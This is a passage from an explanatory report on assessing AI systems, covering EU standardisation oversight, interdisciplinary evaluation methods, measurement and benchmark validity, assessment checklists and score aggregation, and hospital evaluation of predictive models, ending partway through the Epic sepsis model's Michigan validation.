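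Anjinho was satisfied with much of this, but not with the last part. In a letter of 30 April, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had not yet decided whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's part in the process. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so.

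The Ombudsman cleared the Commission's conduct but did not establish that the committee is balanced, and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. A company that relies on the finished standard still cannot look up who wrote it.

The rules may change. In October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation, which it said would widen participation for smaller firms (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Three small-business organisations welcomed the proposal's aims but wanted stronger representation than it offers (SBS, *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026).

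### What different kinds of knowledge catch

Perfectly balancing the members' interests would still leave gaps in what they know. Gornet found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused the committee's technical specialists, and it would confuse a technical specialist from a charity too.

Suppose an employer wants to buy a system that ranks job applicants by how likely they are to stay for two years. The provider reports that the system's predictions are accurate. People with different backgrounds could find different faults in the system.

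| Kind of knowledge | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Domain practice | A recruiter remembers that the firm closed a warehouse, so many of the "leavers" in the data had no choice. |
| Law | A lawyer sees that the system marks down career gaps, which may amount to indirect discrimination against women. |
| Statistics | A statistician points out that the data cover only people the firm hired, so the accuracy figure may not hold for all applicants. |
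| Social-science measurement | A psychologist objects that staying for two years is a poor measure of being good at the job. |
| Ethics | A philosopher asks whether it is acceptable to reject people because others like them left, even if the prediction is accurate. |
| Experience of those affected | A blind applicant cannot finish the timed online form from which the system takes its data. |

None of these faults would show up in the provider's accuracy figure. Some of the people in the table could easily be replaced, since many statisticians would notice the problem with the two-year measure. The recruiter and the blind applicant are harder to replace, because they know facts about this firm and this form that general training doesn't cover. But an employer that invites only one person "with lived experience" will mostly learn about that person's difficulties, which other applicants may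 not share.

### Five traps

The best-known theoretical case for mixed teams is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* by Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), who came from computer science, law and the social sciences. Computer scientists routinely use abstraction, which means treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst and colleagues argue that this habit fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of the social setting that the abstraction leaves out. They describe five traps, which the hiring system can illustrate:

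- **Framing:** the team models only part of the system that has to be fair. The ranking may treat two groups equally, but the recruiter who reads it may still invite only one of them to interviews.
- **Portability:** the team reuses a tool in a setting it does not suit. A model built on call-centre staff may be misleading for nurses.
- **Formalism:** the team takes a formula for the full meaning of fairness. Equal selection rates do not tell a rejected applicant how to contest the decision.
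- **Ripple effect:** the team overlooks how the tool changes the people around it. Applicants may learn to disguise career gaps, and recruiters may stop reading applications.
- **Solutionism:** the team never considers that technology may be the wrong answer. The firm might keep more of its staff by paying them better.

The traps also affect when to involve people. A social scientist who joins after the employer has chosen a product can still point out a framing problem, but the firm has already decided that it wants a ranking tool. Avoiding solutionism requires involving a wider group earlier, while somebody can still propose better pay instead.

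The paper is a conceptual argument. It explains convincingly how a technically competent team can go wrong, but it does not measure how often teams fall into each trap or whether mixed teams fall into them less often.

### Two ways to combine disciplines

One method is the Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Organisers repeat this until opinions settle. Because the experts do not argue face to face, a senior or forceful member is less likely to dominate, and a group of colleagues who all give the same answer would have less influence on the others.

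Lekadir and colleagues (2025) used a modified Delphi process to develop *FUTURE-AI*, a guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare published in the BMJ. Their consortium had 117 experts from 50 countries, including AI scientists, clinical researchers, ethicists and social scientists. Over two years, the experts agreed on six principles (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) and 30 recommended practices.

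The guideline recommends testing a tool on data from outside the place that built it, and separately recommends showing that it is valid in the clinic that will use it. The hospital with the scan reader needed the second kind of check, but a purely technical group might have stopped at the first, since good results at several outside hospitals look like proof that a tool works in general.

The guideline leaves each team to decide how good local performance must be. Delphi rounds favour statements that nearly everyone can accept, and 117 people who work on different diseases could hardly agree on one threshold. The method is therefore better for listing what to check than for setting pass marks.

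Z-Inspection is a process for assessing a particular system. Zicari and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Z-Inspection: A Process to Assess Trustworthy AI*. It has three phases:

1. In the set-up phase, the organisers check for conflicts of interest, assemble a team from several disciplines and agree on what the assessment will cover.
2. In the assessment phase, the team works through scenarios of how people use the system. Members describe problems in their own words, and only then match them to the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 guidelines.
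3. In the resolution phase, the team discusses conflicts between values and makes recommendations.

The order within the second phase is probably the most valuable feature, because a doctor who starts from a scenario can raise a problem that fits none of the seven headings. A team that starts from the headings will tend to look for problems that fit them.

In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), Zicari and colleagues applied the process to a system that monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to possible cardiac arrests. The team included philosophers, social scientists, lawyers, doctors and technical experts. They warned that the developers had built the system on calls from a largely Danish population, so nobody knew how well it would work for callers with other accents. They also found it unclear how much weight a dispatcher should give an alert.

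Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested the same system in a randomised trial, published in JAMA Network Open. Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An accurate alert does little good if dispatchers do not act on it, and someone who studies how people work with machines is more likely to ask whether they will than someone who studies only the model.

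### Whether wider participation improves systems

The Copenhagen assessment shows that a mixed team can find serious problems, but a smaller or more technical team might have found them too. A fair test would give the same system to several teams, some mixed and some drawn from one discipline, and compare how many real faults each found. No such study seems to have been published. The claim that interdisciplinary teams produce better criteria or safer systems rests on theory, case studies and common sense.

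Some comparative evidence exists on related questions, and the most direct concerns public participation. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They trained one language model on the public's rules and another on rules written by the developer, Anthropic. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and did equally well in language and mathematics.

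The result is encouraging, but the comparison involved one set of public rules and one set of company rules. The difference may come from their wording, and a second group of 1,000 people might have written a worse set. The researchers also had to decide which statements to merge and how to turn votes into training instructions.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee et al., 2019) describes an algorithm that decides where a food donation service sends each donation. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped to build it. The researchers found that it distributed food more fairly than staff had before. They did not build a second algorithm without the participants, so the gain could have come from using an algorithm rather than from involving these groups in its design.

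Evidence on the make-up of technical teams is more mixed. *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which about 400 AI engineers built algorithms to predict people's mathematical ability. It found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups gave better results. The experiment did not compare disciplines, but if the same pattern holds for them, an organisation would gain little from replacing its engineer with a philosopher and more from combining their judgments.

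The lack of direct evidence gives evaluators a reason to keep simple records. A hospital that notes who first raised each fault, and whether the fault proved real, would know after ten purchases which committee members it most needed to keep.

### The costs

Wide participation is slow. The FUTURE-AI consortium needed two years, which is too long for a hospital that has to replace a product by the spring. The hospital can save time by using an existing general list of criteria and asking its own staff and patients only about what is specific to the hospital.

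A more serious problem is that a varied group may hide its disagreements in vague wording. Gornet concludes that standards bodies keep AI standards general to avoid hard choices about values. The standards then repeat the ethics charters they were supposed to make precise. Gornet also attributes the vagueness to the need to cover very different systems in every sector, and therefore recommends writing standards for specific uses. A group drafting standards for hiring tools would still have to argue about bias, but its members would be arguing about the same decision.

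A group can also publish its disagreements. If eight members want a 90% accuracy threshold and four want 95%, a report of that split is more useful to a buyer than a unanimous call for "appropriate accuracy".

Organisers may ask people for their views without giving them any power. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people on limited points and seldom let them decide whether the system should be built. Z-Inspection has the same weakness because its team can only make recommendations. Amsterdam went ahead with a pilot of its welfare screening model even though its council of welfare recipients objected.

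Advice from a group without a veto can still be useful if the organisation acts on it. But participants give up time, and the organisation gains credibility from their names even when it ignores them. An organiser who does not want to give the group a veto could give it a smaller power, such as the right to require one more test before launch or to have its objection published with the decision. Members should know what power they will have before they agree to take part.

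## Turning principles into measurable criteria

A drafting group may agree within minutes that a system needs effective human oversight. Its members then have to define "effective human oversight", choose an indicator and justify it, set a threshold, decide how much data the test needs, and agree on what happens when a system fails. The threshold is the easiest of these to argue about because it is a number, but a poor indicator does more damage because changing the threshold can't fix it.

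### A criterion for human oversight

De Santis and Esposito, in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, read the EU's AI Act as requiring that human intervention be possible and meaningful. Their example metrics are the share of cases with a human in the loop, the time a person takes to intervene, and whether an override is available. These are easy to collect. But suppose a city uses an AI system to draft decisions on housing benefit, and the caseworkers who are supposed to review each draft before it goes out approve them all unread. Every case would still have a human in the loop and an override available.

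The city wants to know whether the caseworkers notice mistakes, so it makes these choices:

1. Concept: oversight is effective if caseworkers find wrong drafts and correct them before they reach the applicant.
2. Indicator: the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch. Staff slip drafts with known mistakes, such as a child missing from the household, into the normal workload.
3. Justification: nobody can count the real errors that get through, because a missed error usually leaves no trace. With planted errors, the city knows the right answer.
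4. Threshold: 90%. The city expects about 200 wrong drafts a month, so this would let 20 wrong decisions through, which its complaints office could handle.
5. Sample: 100 planted errors.
6. Consequence: if the caseworkers fall short, the city postpones the launch, reduces their daily load and tests again with new errors.

The caseworkers catch 80 of the 100. A different hundred errors would have given a slightly different result, so the city calculates a 95% confidence interval. If it repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. For an observed share *p* and *n* planted errors, with *z* = 1.96, a common formula (the Wilson interval) is

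(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here it runs from about 71% to 87%. Even the upper end is below 90%, so the office does not meet the criterion.

A result of 90 out of 100 would have been harder to judge, because its interval runs from 83% to 94%. The city could pass the office because the observed share reached 90%, or require the lower end of the interval to reach 90%. The stricter rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to launch the system, but it needs a large sample to work well.

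| Planted errors | Catches needed under the stricter rule | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Impossible, since even 20 catches leave the lower end at 84% | 0% |
| 35 | 35 | 17% |
| 100 | 96 | 44% |
| 400 | 372 | 97% |

Under the strict rule, an office that really catches 95% of mistakes would fail a test of 100 errors more often than it passed. The lenient rule can pass an office that falls short. An office with a true rate of 85% has about a 10% chance of catching at least 90 out of 100, and a 27% chance of passing at least once if the city lets it try three times. The city should therefore set the number of retests in advance, along with the threshold.

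The formula for the interval also treats each planted error as a separate trial. Suppose ten caseworkers received ten errors each, and eight caught all of theirs while two caught none. The total would still be 80 out of 100, but the city would have learned about only ten people, which is much less information than 100 separate trials would provide. It would also need to talk to the two caseworkers who caught nothing.

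### From constructs to measurements

Social scientists use the term construct for an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as effective oversight. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the methods that psychologists and political scientists use for constructs into the study of computer systems. They start with the measurement model, the set of assumptions that connects a construct to things people can observe. Many systems rely on such a model even though their makers never wrote it down.

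Jacobs and Wallach begin with height, a simple thing to measure. Each reading is the true height plus an error, and if the errors centre on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, though, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so collecting more profiles does not remove the error. Similarly, planting 400 unrealistic errors instead of 100 would give the city a narrower interval, but still around the wrong number.

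A measurement should first be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. One New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teacher effectiveness and 96 the next year, though nobody's teaching is likely to change that much. In Britain, the Universal Credit benefits system counted income over a rolling month that began when a person made a claim. Someone who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have found this problem by moving the start date and checking whether the income stayed the same.

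A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Some American health programmes use predictive models to select patients with complex needs for extra care. Many of these models assume that the patients who will cost the most have the greatest needs. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black. A developer could have confirmed that the model predicted costs accurately and still missed the problem.

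Comparing a new measure with an old one can mislead if both have the same flaw. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to no arrest. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement can give a false sense of security.

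They treat construct validity as a matter of degree, for which an evaluator collects several kinds of evidence. The city could examine its planted-error test under all seven of their headings:

| Kind of validity | What the city could check | A result that should worry it |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the scores look plausible to people who know the office | The same team scores 60% one week and 95% the next |
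| Content | Whether the planted errors cover the mistakes that matter | All are missing entries, and none is a misreading of the law |
| Convergent | Whether the score agrees with a careful second review of real cases | The second review finds many missed errors in a high-scoring team |
| Discriminant | Whether the score also reflects something unrelated | Caseworkers recognise planted drafts by their file numbers |
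| Predictive | Whether high-scoring teams have fewer decisions overturned on appeal | There is no relationship |
| Hypothesis | Whether the score falls when the workload doubles, as one would expect | It stays the same |
| Consequential | What happens once the office starts to use the score | Caseworkers hunt for planted errors and skim everything else |

### What the oversight test still misses

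The most obvious gap is false alarms. A caseworker who rejected every draft would catch 100% of the planted errors. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain planted errors and the rest are correct. It catches 90 of the errors but also rejects 270 correct drafts. The team meets the 90% threshold, yet three in four of the drafts it rejects are correct, and applicants wait longer for their money. The city needs a second criterion that limits the share of correct drafts that caseworkers reject.

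People who plant errors also tend to plant the kinds they can think of. There is a close parallel in software testing. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) presents a tool for linking requirements to test evidence. The tool's developers seeded defects of their own design and found that its checker caught the ones that matched its rules and missed the others. The city would do better to copy real mistakes from past appeals and ask someone outside the project to invent a few more.

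Caseworkers may also stop looking for mistakes if they rarely see one. In the test, one draft in ten is wrong, but in use it may be one in 200. Planting errors at the realistic rate would solve this, but the office would then have to process 20,000 drafts to collect results on 100 planted errors.

Finally, the city's definition of oversight included correcting mistakes as well as noticing them. A caseworker may see that a draft is wrong and approve it anyway, because the manager counts completed files or because overriding the system requires a written justification. The override metrics that De Santis and Esposito list are a useful supplement here. The planted-error test still has value, but the city should describe its result narrowly, as the share of certain planted errors that its caseworkers caught under test conditions.

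### Generative AI as a measurement problem

The housing system has one job, whereas a chatbot can produce almost any text, and the concepts people want to measure in its output are often abstract and disputed. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is therefore a social science measurement problem. Political scientists have measured contested ideas such as democracy and ideology for more than fifty years, and the authors want AI researchers to borrow their methods. They adapt a framework with four levels and illustrate it with text that demeans social groups:

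- The background concept covers everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
- The systematized concept is an explicit definition. The evaluators might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and count particular language patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease.
- The measurement instruments are the practical means of counting, such as written guidelines for the people who label the text and a rule for adding up their labels.
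- The measurements are the resulting numbers for a particular set of outputs.

Machine learning researchers often appear to jump from the first level to the third, according to the paper's earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024). For example, a researcher decides to measure "toxicity", finds a dataset with that name and reports a score. The definition of toxicity is then only implicit in the dataset and its labelling rules, where few people outside the field will look for it.

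Writing the definition down separately helps the mixed groups that draft criteria. A disability advocate may have no opinion about scoring code but can see that a list of language patterns contains no slurs. A separate definition also helps people find out what they disagree about. If two teams accept the same definition and get different scores, at least one team's instrument is flawed. If their definitions differ, both may have measured correctly, and more data will not resolve the disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about fairness, where arguments over formulas are often about values.

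The framework does not specify which definition to choose, and it adds work. To measure demeaning text, evaluators have to read the research literature, select the groups, write guidelines, train the people who label the text and run pilots. They also have to recheck the instrument's validity each time they use it in a new context. A small firm adding a chatbot to its website is unlikely to do all this, but it could still write a paragraph defining what it wants to avoid before it looks for a test.

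### How well benchmarks measure what they claim to

Much of the evidence about language models comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmarks support the claims people base on them. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445 benchmarks, mostly by keyword and with the help of a language model. 29 experts then reviewed those benchmarks.

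| Feature of the benchmark | Share |
|---|---|
| Its authors define what it measures | 78.2% |
| They offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| They compare models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| They use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| It uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions given, 47.8% concerned concepts whose meaning is contested. Benchmarks for alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as people intend, often had this problem, since "harmlessness" has many possible meanings. The evidence offered for validity could be as little as an argument that the benchmark's design reflected what users want, so the share with good validity may be much lower than the 53.4% that addressed the question.

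The 16% figure is perhaps the most embarrassing, because calculating an interval takes minutes. A buyer comparing two models that scored 82% and 80% usually cannot tell whether the difference would appear again on a second set of questions.

Bean and colleagues point to a subtler fault in mathematics questions from AIME, an American competition that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a set format, and a model may lose marks for the format even when its answer is correct. The reviewers recommend testing formatting separately.

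These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so differences of a few points mean little. The review includes no papers after 2024, but the problem has continued since then. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

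One way to improve measurement is to compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions: scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities. The second condition matters because the largest models tend to do better at nearly everything. If a mathematics test correlated as strongly with a history test as with other mathematics tests, it might only be measuring a model's general capability.

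### Four ready-made instruments

Most organisations will not design their tests from scratch. They can choose among existing instruments, which differ in what they examine and in how much of the work the user must do.

| Instrument | What it examines | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| ALTAI (2020) | One AI system, under the seven European requirements | Scores by requirement and a list of recommendations |
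| Responsible AI Question Bank (2024) | An AI project or organisation | Answers to linked questions at three levels |
| ETSI TR 104 180 (2026) | A dataset | Values for 18 metrics |
| TEVV-Athlon (2026 draft) | Whatever the organisation decides it needs to know | A custom assessment |

ALTAI, the European expert group's assessment list, has a web version that turns a user's answers into a radar diagram with one axis for each requirement. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud tried this version in 2026 on a product recommender in a Norwegian marketplace for used goods. Three researchers each assessed the recommender independently, and two marketplace employees assessed it jointly. All four assessments used the same tool and an agreed scope, and the researchers had practised on one requirement beforehand.

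The transparency scores were zero, about 3, about 3 and about 4. The marketplace gave the highest score, although it had bought the recommender ready-made and could not answer several questions about its inner workings. Its employees gave their own system low scores for fairness and robustness, so favoritism alone does not explain the high transparency score. Tokas and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the assessors' expertise and assumptions and partly to missing documents. They conclude that the diagrams are useful for discussion but not objective measurements of trustworthiness.

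Four assessments of one recommender system cannot establish how reliable ALTAI is in general, but a buyer who receives a single completed form cannot tell whether a second assessor would have produced a similar one. The marketplace found the exercise "very little useful" for judging quality, because many questions seemed to assume that the user had built the system. Its recommendations included a "stop button", which makes sense for a robot but hardly for a system that lists second-hand goods.

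In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried to consolidate the growing number of checklists. They extracted 382 questions from five sources: ALTAI, NIST's framework, Canada's impact assessment for government algorithms, an assurance framework from New South Wales, and Microsoft's impact assessment guide. Merging similar questions left 293, and a later revision reduced the number to 245. The bank links broad questions for executives to detailed ones for developers, so that an executive's "yes" should be based on the developers' answers.

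Most of the questions can be answered with a yes or no. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this can encourage a checkbox mentality, and they want users to supply evidence with each answer. This is sensible, because an office that catches 95% of errors and one that catches 20% would both answer "yes" to "Do people oversee the system?" However, the question bank does not focus on quality metrics, so users still have to decide what counts as good evidence.

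The standards body ETSI went further towards measurement, but only for data. Its technical report TR 104 180 gives formulas for 18 metrics in four groups, covering basic quality, usability, fairness and privacy. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes a trial on two public datasets. Sensor readings from aircraft engines did well. In a set of US census data, about 31% of men and 11% of women were labelled high earners, which the report treats as a warning sign of bias. Age, race, sex and country together were also enough to single out some individuals.

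Construct validity is a useful check on the census result. The gap could arise because the data are wrong, because the sample is unrepresentative, or because men in the survey did earn more. In the last case, the dataset would accurately record an unequal labour market, which might make it suitable for research on pay but not for a system that decides who gets a loan. The metric doesn't show which explanation is right, so a warning should lead to an investigation before anyone changes the data.

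### TEVV-Athlon

In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for building assessments, and took comments on it until 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out four stages an organisation follows to create its own "TEVV-Athlon". In a TEVV-Athlon, Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026), a short university notice, describes Blocks as "targeted measurement domains".

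Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the stages. The housing office could apply them roughly as follows:

1. Articulate and organize: the city states that it wants to know whether caseworkers prevent wrong decisions.
2. Define and construct: it chooses Blocks, such as error detection and wrongful rejection, and designs a way to get data on each. A two-week trial with planted errors could be an Event, and software that records each caseworker's corrections could be a Tool.
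3. Apply and measure: it runs the trial and collects the data.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: it works out what the results mean for the launch and what they leave uncertain.

Like the framework of Wallach and colleagues, the method defines the concept before designing the instrument to measure it. The last stage also lets the organisation assess whether its test was any good, a step that checklists usually lack.

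Marks, a consultant on technology risk, particularly welcomes the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful when people make it a target. If the city paid bonuses for catching planted errors, its caseworkers would learn to recognise the planted ones. NIST recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real use, which makes the results harder to game.

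Marks considers the draft's flexibility part of its value, but that flexibility also lets an organisation set itself easy objectives. A housing office could define its aim as faster decisions, assess speed carefully and never measure errors. Two offices could each complete a TEVV-Athlon and have no results in common. The method will probably suit an organisation that wants to learn about its system better than one that has to satisfy a sceptical outsider.

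### What the tools cover, and whether they work

These four instruments are a tiny fraction of the tools available. Papademas and colleagues found that many of the 938 tools in the OECD's catalogue address transparency and fairness, but far fewer address explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Tools that teach people how to assess AI were the least common type. The catalogue's 24 trust marks, which certify systems that meet certain criteria, mostly concern testing and monitoring. They focus much less on design and data collection, although a team can still change an indicator easily during design.

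Papademas and colleagues counted the tools under the OECD's labels, without checking the labels or testing the tools. A large number of fairness tools may mean that fairness is well covered, or that many people have built similar software because fairness is comparatively easy to express in formulas. Some common metrics also call for caution. De Santis and Esposito's examples for explainability are the completeness of a system's documentation and the share of outputs explained with SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a result. A provider could score 100% on both with explanations that are misleading or that no applicant understands.

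*UGAF-ITS* (2026), a governance framework for AI in transport, sets out three levels of evidence that help in judging whether an instrument works. Internal verification shows that the parts of a framework fit together, and a scenario demonstration shows that it behaves as designed in different settings. External validation requires independent experts, real audits or use in a working organisation. *UGAF-ITS* reports the first two and states that it lacks the third.

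ETSI's trial on two datasets is closest to a scenario demonstration. The Question Bank has somewhat better support, because its developers used it in interviews with eight AI projects and then revised it, though they were assessing their own product. ALTAI had a large pilot and has now had an outside trial, in which assessors seriously disagreed. The other two might do just as badly if four people applied them independently to the same system, so this result doesn't show that ALTAI is the least reliable of the three. None of these trials followed systems into use to see whether those with good results caused less harm, which is what a buyer would most want to know.

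### What a total score hides

Organisations often want a single overall score, especially when choosing between products. For example, a hospital might score two scan-reading products out of 100 on each of five criteria, and require at least 70 on every criterion and an average of at least 75.

| Criterion | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40 | 78 |
| Security | 95 | 80 |
| Privacy | 95 | 80 |
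| Transparency | 90 | 80 |
| Accountability | 90 | 82 |
| Average | 82 | 80 |

System A has the higher average although it fails on accuracy, so if the hospital looks only at the bottom row, it will buy the product that misses the disease.

Giving accuracy more weight helps only if the weight is large enough. System A still passes with an average of 75 when accuracy counts double, but fails with an average of 70 when it counts triple. The result depends on a weighting that few readers of the final score will see, and a provider who helps set the weights can influence the result without changing the product.

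Counting checklist answers causes the same problem. A system with nine "yes" answers out of ten scores 90% for responsibility, even if the one "no" means that nobody tested it on local patients.

NIST has experimented with an alternative in ARIA, its programme for testing AI in realistic settings. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes an instrument that outputs a tree, in which each level summarises the more detailed results below it. A reader who sees a mediocre overall result can follow the branches to find its source. This makes a failed criterion easier to find, though a hurried reader could still stop at the top level. After the first pilot, NIST was still working out how to weight the indicators and how to carry uncertainty up through the tree.

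The simplest protection is to require a pass on every criterion, whatever the average, but each test has some random error, so more tests make a good system more likely to fail at least one. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it has a 77% chance of passing all five and only a 36% chance of passing twenty. A hospital with a long list of strict minimums would reject many good products by chance. It makes more sense to keep strict minimums for the few criteria where nothing else can compensate for a failure, such as finding the disease, and to test those with samples large enough to give reliable results.

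## Testing first whether the system works

A hospital that requires an AI system to reach a minimum score for detecting a disease is checking whether the system works, a step many ethics guidelines leave out. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people who write about the dangers of AI, including critics, usually assume that the systems work. They call this the functionality assumption. They acknowledge that functionality is hard to define, since a product can meet its seller's specification without solving the buyer's problem.

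A review of AI ethics guidelines found that few acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised. The tests that organisations run have the same gap. Auditors of hiring tools mostly check whether the tool selects people from different groups at similar rates, and rarely check whether it picks good employees. Similarly, an explanation that tells a rejected borrower how to get a better score is no help if the score doesn't predict whether they will repay a loan.

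Raji and colleagues want people to ask first whether a system works, because the answer can make the other questions unnecessary. A product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. They also think failure is easier to prove than unfairness. People who disagree about what fairness means can still agree that most of a system's flags were wrong.

### Four classes of failure

To show how systems fail, Raji and colleagues took a crowdsourced database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them into four classes:

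- Impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face. Better engineering could not have saved it, because a face holds no information about whether its owner will commit crimes.
- Engineering failures. Idaho built a formula to set limits on public assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its builders had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors, and then used the rest. Some people's support fell sharply, and the state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure.
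- Failures after deployment. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely.
- Failures of communication. The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition product at its default setting, and it matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter setting, but that advice was buried in manuals, and at least one police client said it had not known.

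Each class needs a different remedy. In Las Vegas, the police needed a rule about photographs, and more software testing would not have helped. A more capable model would have helped little in any of the four cases, so the argument still holds even though AI has improved greatly since 2021.

The paper has weaker evidence for its opening claim that deployed AI systems "often do not work", because a database of incidents cannot show how often systems fail.

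### Whether anyone runs the tests

Some frameworks do put function first. NIST's framework, which came out seven months after Raji and colleagues' paper, treats "valid and reliable" as the base for its other characteristics. Raji and colleagues themselves noted that US guidance on medical software stressed performance, and that the draft AI Act required performance checks before sale. Their complaint no longer fits the leading frameworks very well. It may still apply to what organisations do, because NIST's framework is voluntary and a buyer can start with whichever characteristic is easiest to document.

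US hospitals provide the best figures on this. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024. Those hospitals said that they evaluated it as follows:

| Evaluation, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Any |
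|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 74% |
| Checks after launch | 58% | 20% | 79% |

In 2023, only 63% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, so testing seems to be getting more thorough. But the figures are self-reported, usually by the chief information officer, and about half of hospitals did not respond. A "yes" could mean a study of 30,000 patients or a brief check in a spreadsheet. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy.

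The share of hospitals that test their models also depends on what counts as a test. Using the same 2023 survey, University of Minnesota researchers found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy, while Chang and colleagues count 80%. According to Healthcare Dive, the 61% had tested models on their own health system's data. Comparing the 61% with the 82% for 2024 would not show that local testing had jumped.

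Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to run local evaluations. They also have less money and expertise, and the Minnesota researchers point out that poorer hospitals tend to buy models off the shelf. These models most need a local test because their developers built them using data from other hospitals' patients.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

The best-documented off-the-shelf model predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, included the model in its software, and 170 of its customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it by 2021. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert.

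Epic reported that the model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above one who does not (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first independent validation of the model in 2021. They used records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis by clinical criteria similar to those that US health agencies use. They then checked whether the model's score had reached 6, the hospital's alert threshold, before the patient met those criteria. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays.

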